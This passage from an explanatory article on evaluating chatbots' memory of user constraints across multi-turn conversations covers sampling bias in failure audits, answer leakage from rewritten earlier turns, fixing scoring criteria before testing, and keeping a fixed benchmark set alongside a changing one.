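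The sample came from a pool already filtered for likely problems, so the 72.2% doesn't measure how often the chatbot fails. The audit also counted only the most serious failure in each conversation, so a forgotten preference could go unrecorded if the chatbot also made a worse mistake. Even so, the audit helps show the relative importance of recall tests, since constraint memory was only the fourth most common of the six failure types, and precise execution was the most common.

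The selection problem remained even though the tasks started from real failures, because the researchers chose the final tasks partly by how difficult a panel of models found them. They hid the models' names, which prevents deliberate targeting, but any tested model on that panel would still have influenced which tasks remained. The selection was also much stricter for some task types than for others, as the last column shows, so we can't tell from the scores which ability is weakest in ordinary use.

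Deciding how to score responses before testing offers better protection. Ye and colleagues fixed the correct answers and scoring criteria before they added distracting turns or tested any models, so they couldn't adjust the criteria to produce more failures.

In one of their extra experiments, models averaged 44.3% on the constraint-memory tasks when they continued from their own earlier replies, 53.4% when they continued from GPT-5.5's, and 41.2% with the earlier replies removed. GPT-5.5's replies often turned a casual remark about a cat into an explicit condition, such as choosing plants that are safe for pets. In a recall test, this leaks the answer because the model no longer has to rely on the original remark. If scores rise after a template revision, the evaluator should check whether the new turns have prompted the assistant to repeat the target instruction.

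### A fixed set and a changing set

Evaluators need one set of conversations that stays the same, so they can compare models over time, and another that changes, so they can find new failures.

The fixed set keeps the same versions of the personas, scenarios, templates, rubrics, simulator and judge. It should include recall turns that current models pass as well as ones they fail. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that fixing one failure can create others, and a set containing only old failures would not show when a model starts to forget things it used to remember.

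The changing set can follow a loop like CoReflect's, with real conversations as an additional source. *GrowLoop* (2026) also revises rubrics and test cases together. It draws on 1,767 real conversations between users and AI for its scenes and personas, because cases generated from a rubric can only test what the rubric already covers. It saves each version of the rubrics with the matching cases, so an evaluator can see which rubric produced which score.

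Pass rates from the changing set shouldn't appear in a ranking, because the evaluator keeps adding cases that some models failed. A useful new case can enter the next edition of the fixed set after people have checked it and the evaluator has run its controls. The evaluator should report results separately for models used to select the case.

The fixed set will eventually need a new edition, for example when most models pass everything or the judge is no longer available. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends running some of the same systems on both editions. Suppose an older model scores 82% on the first edition and 68% on the second, and a newer model scores 76% on the second. The newer model is 8 points ahead on the second edition, but it would seem worse if the older model had been tested only on the first.
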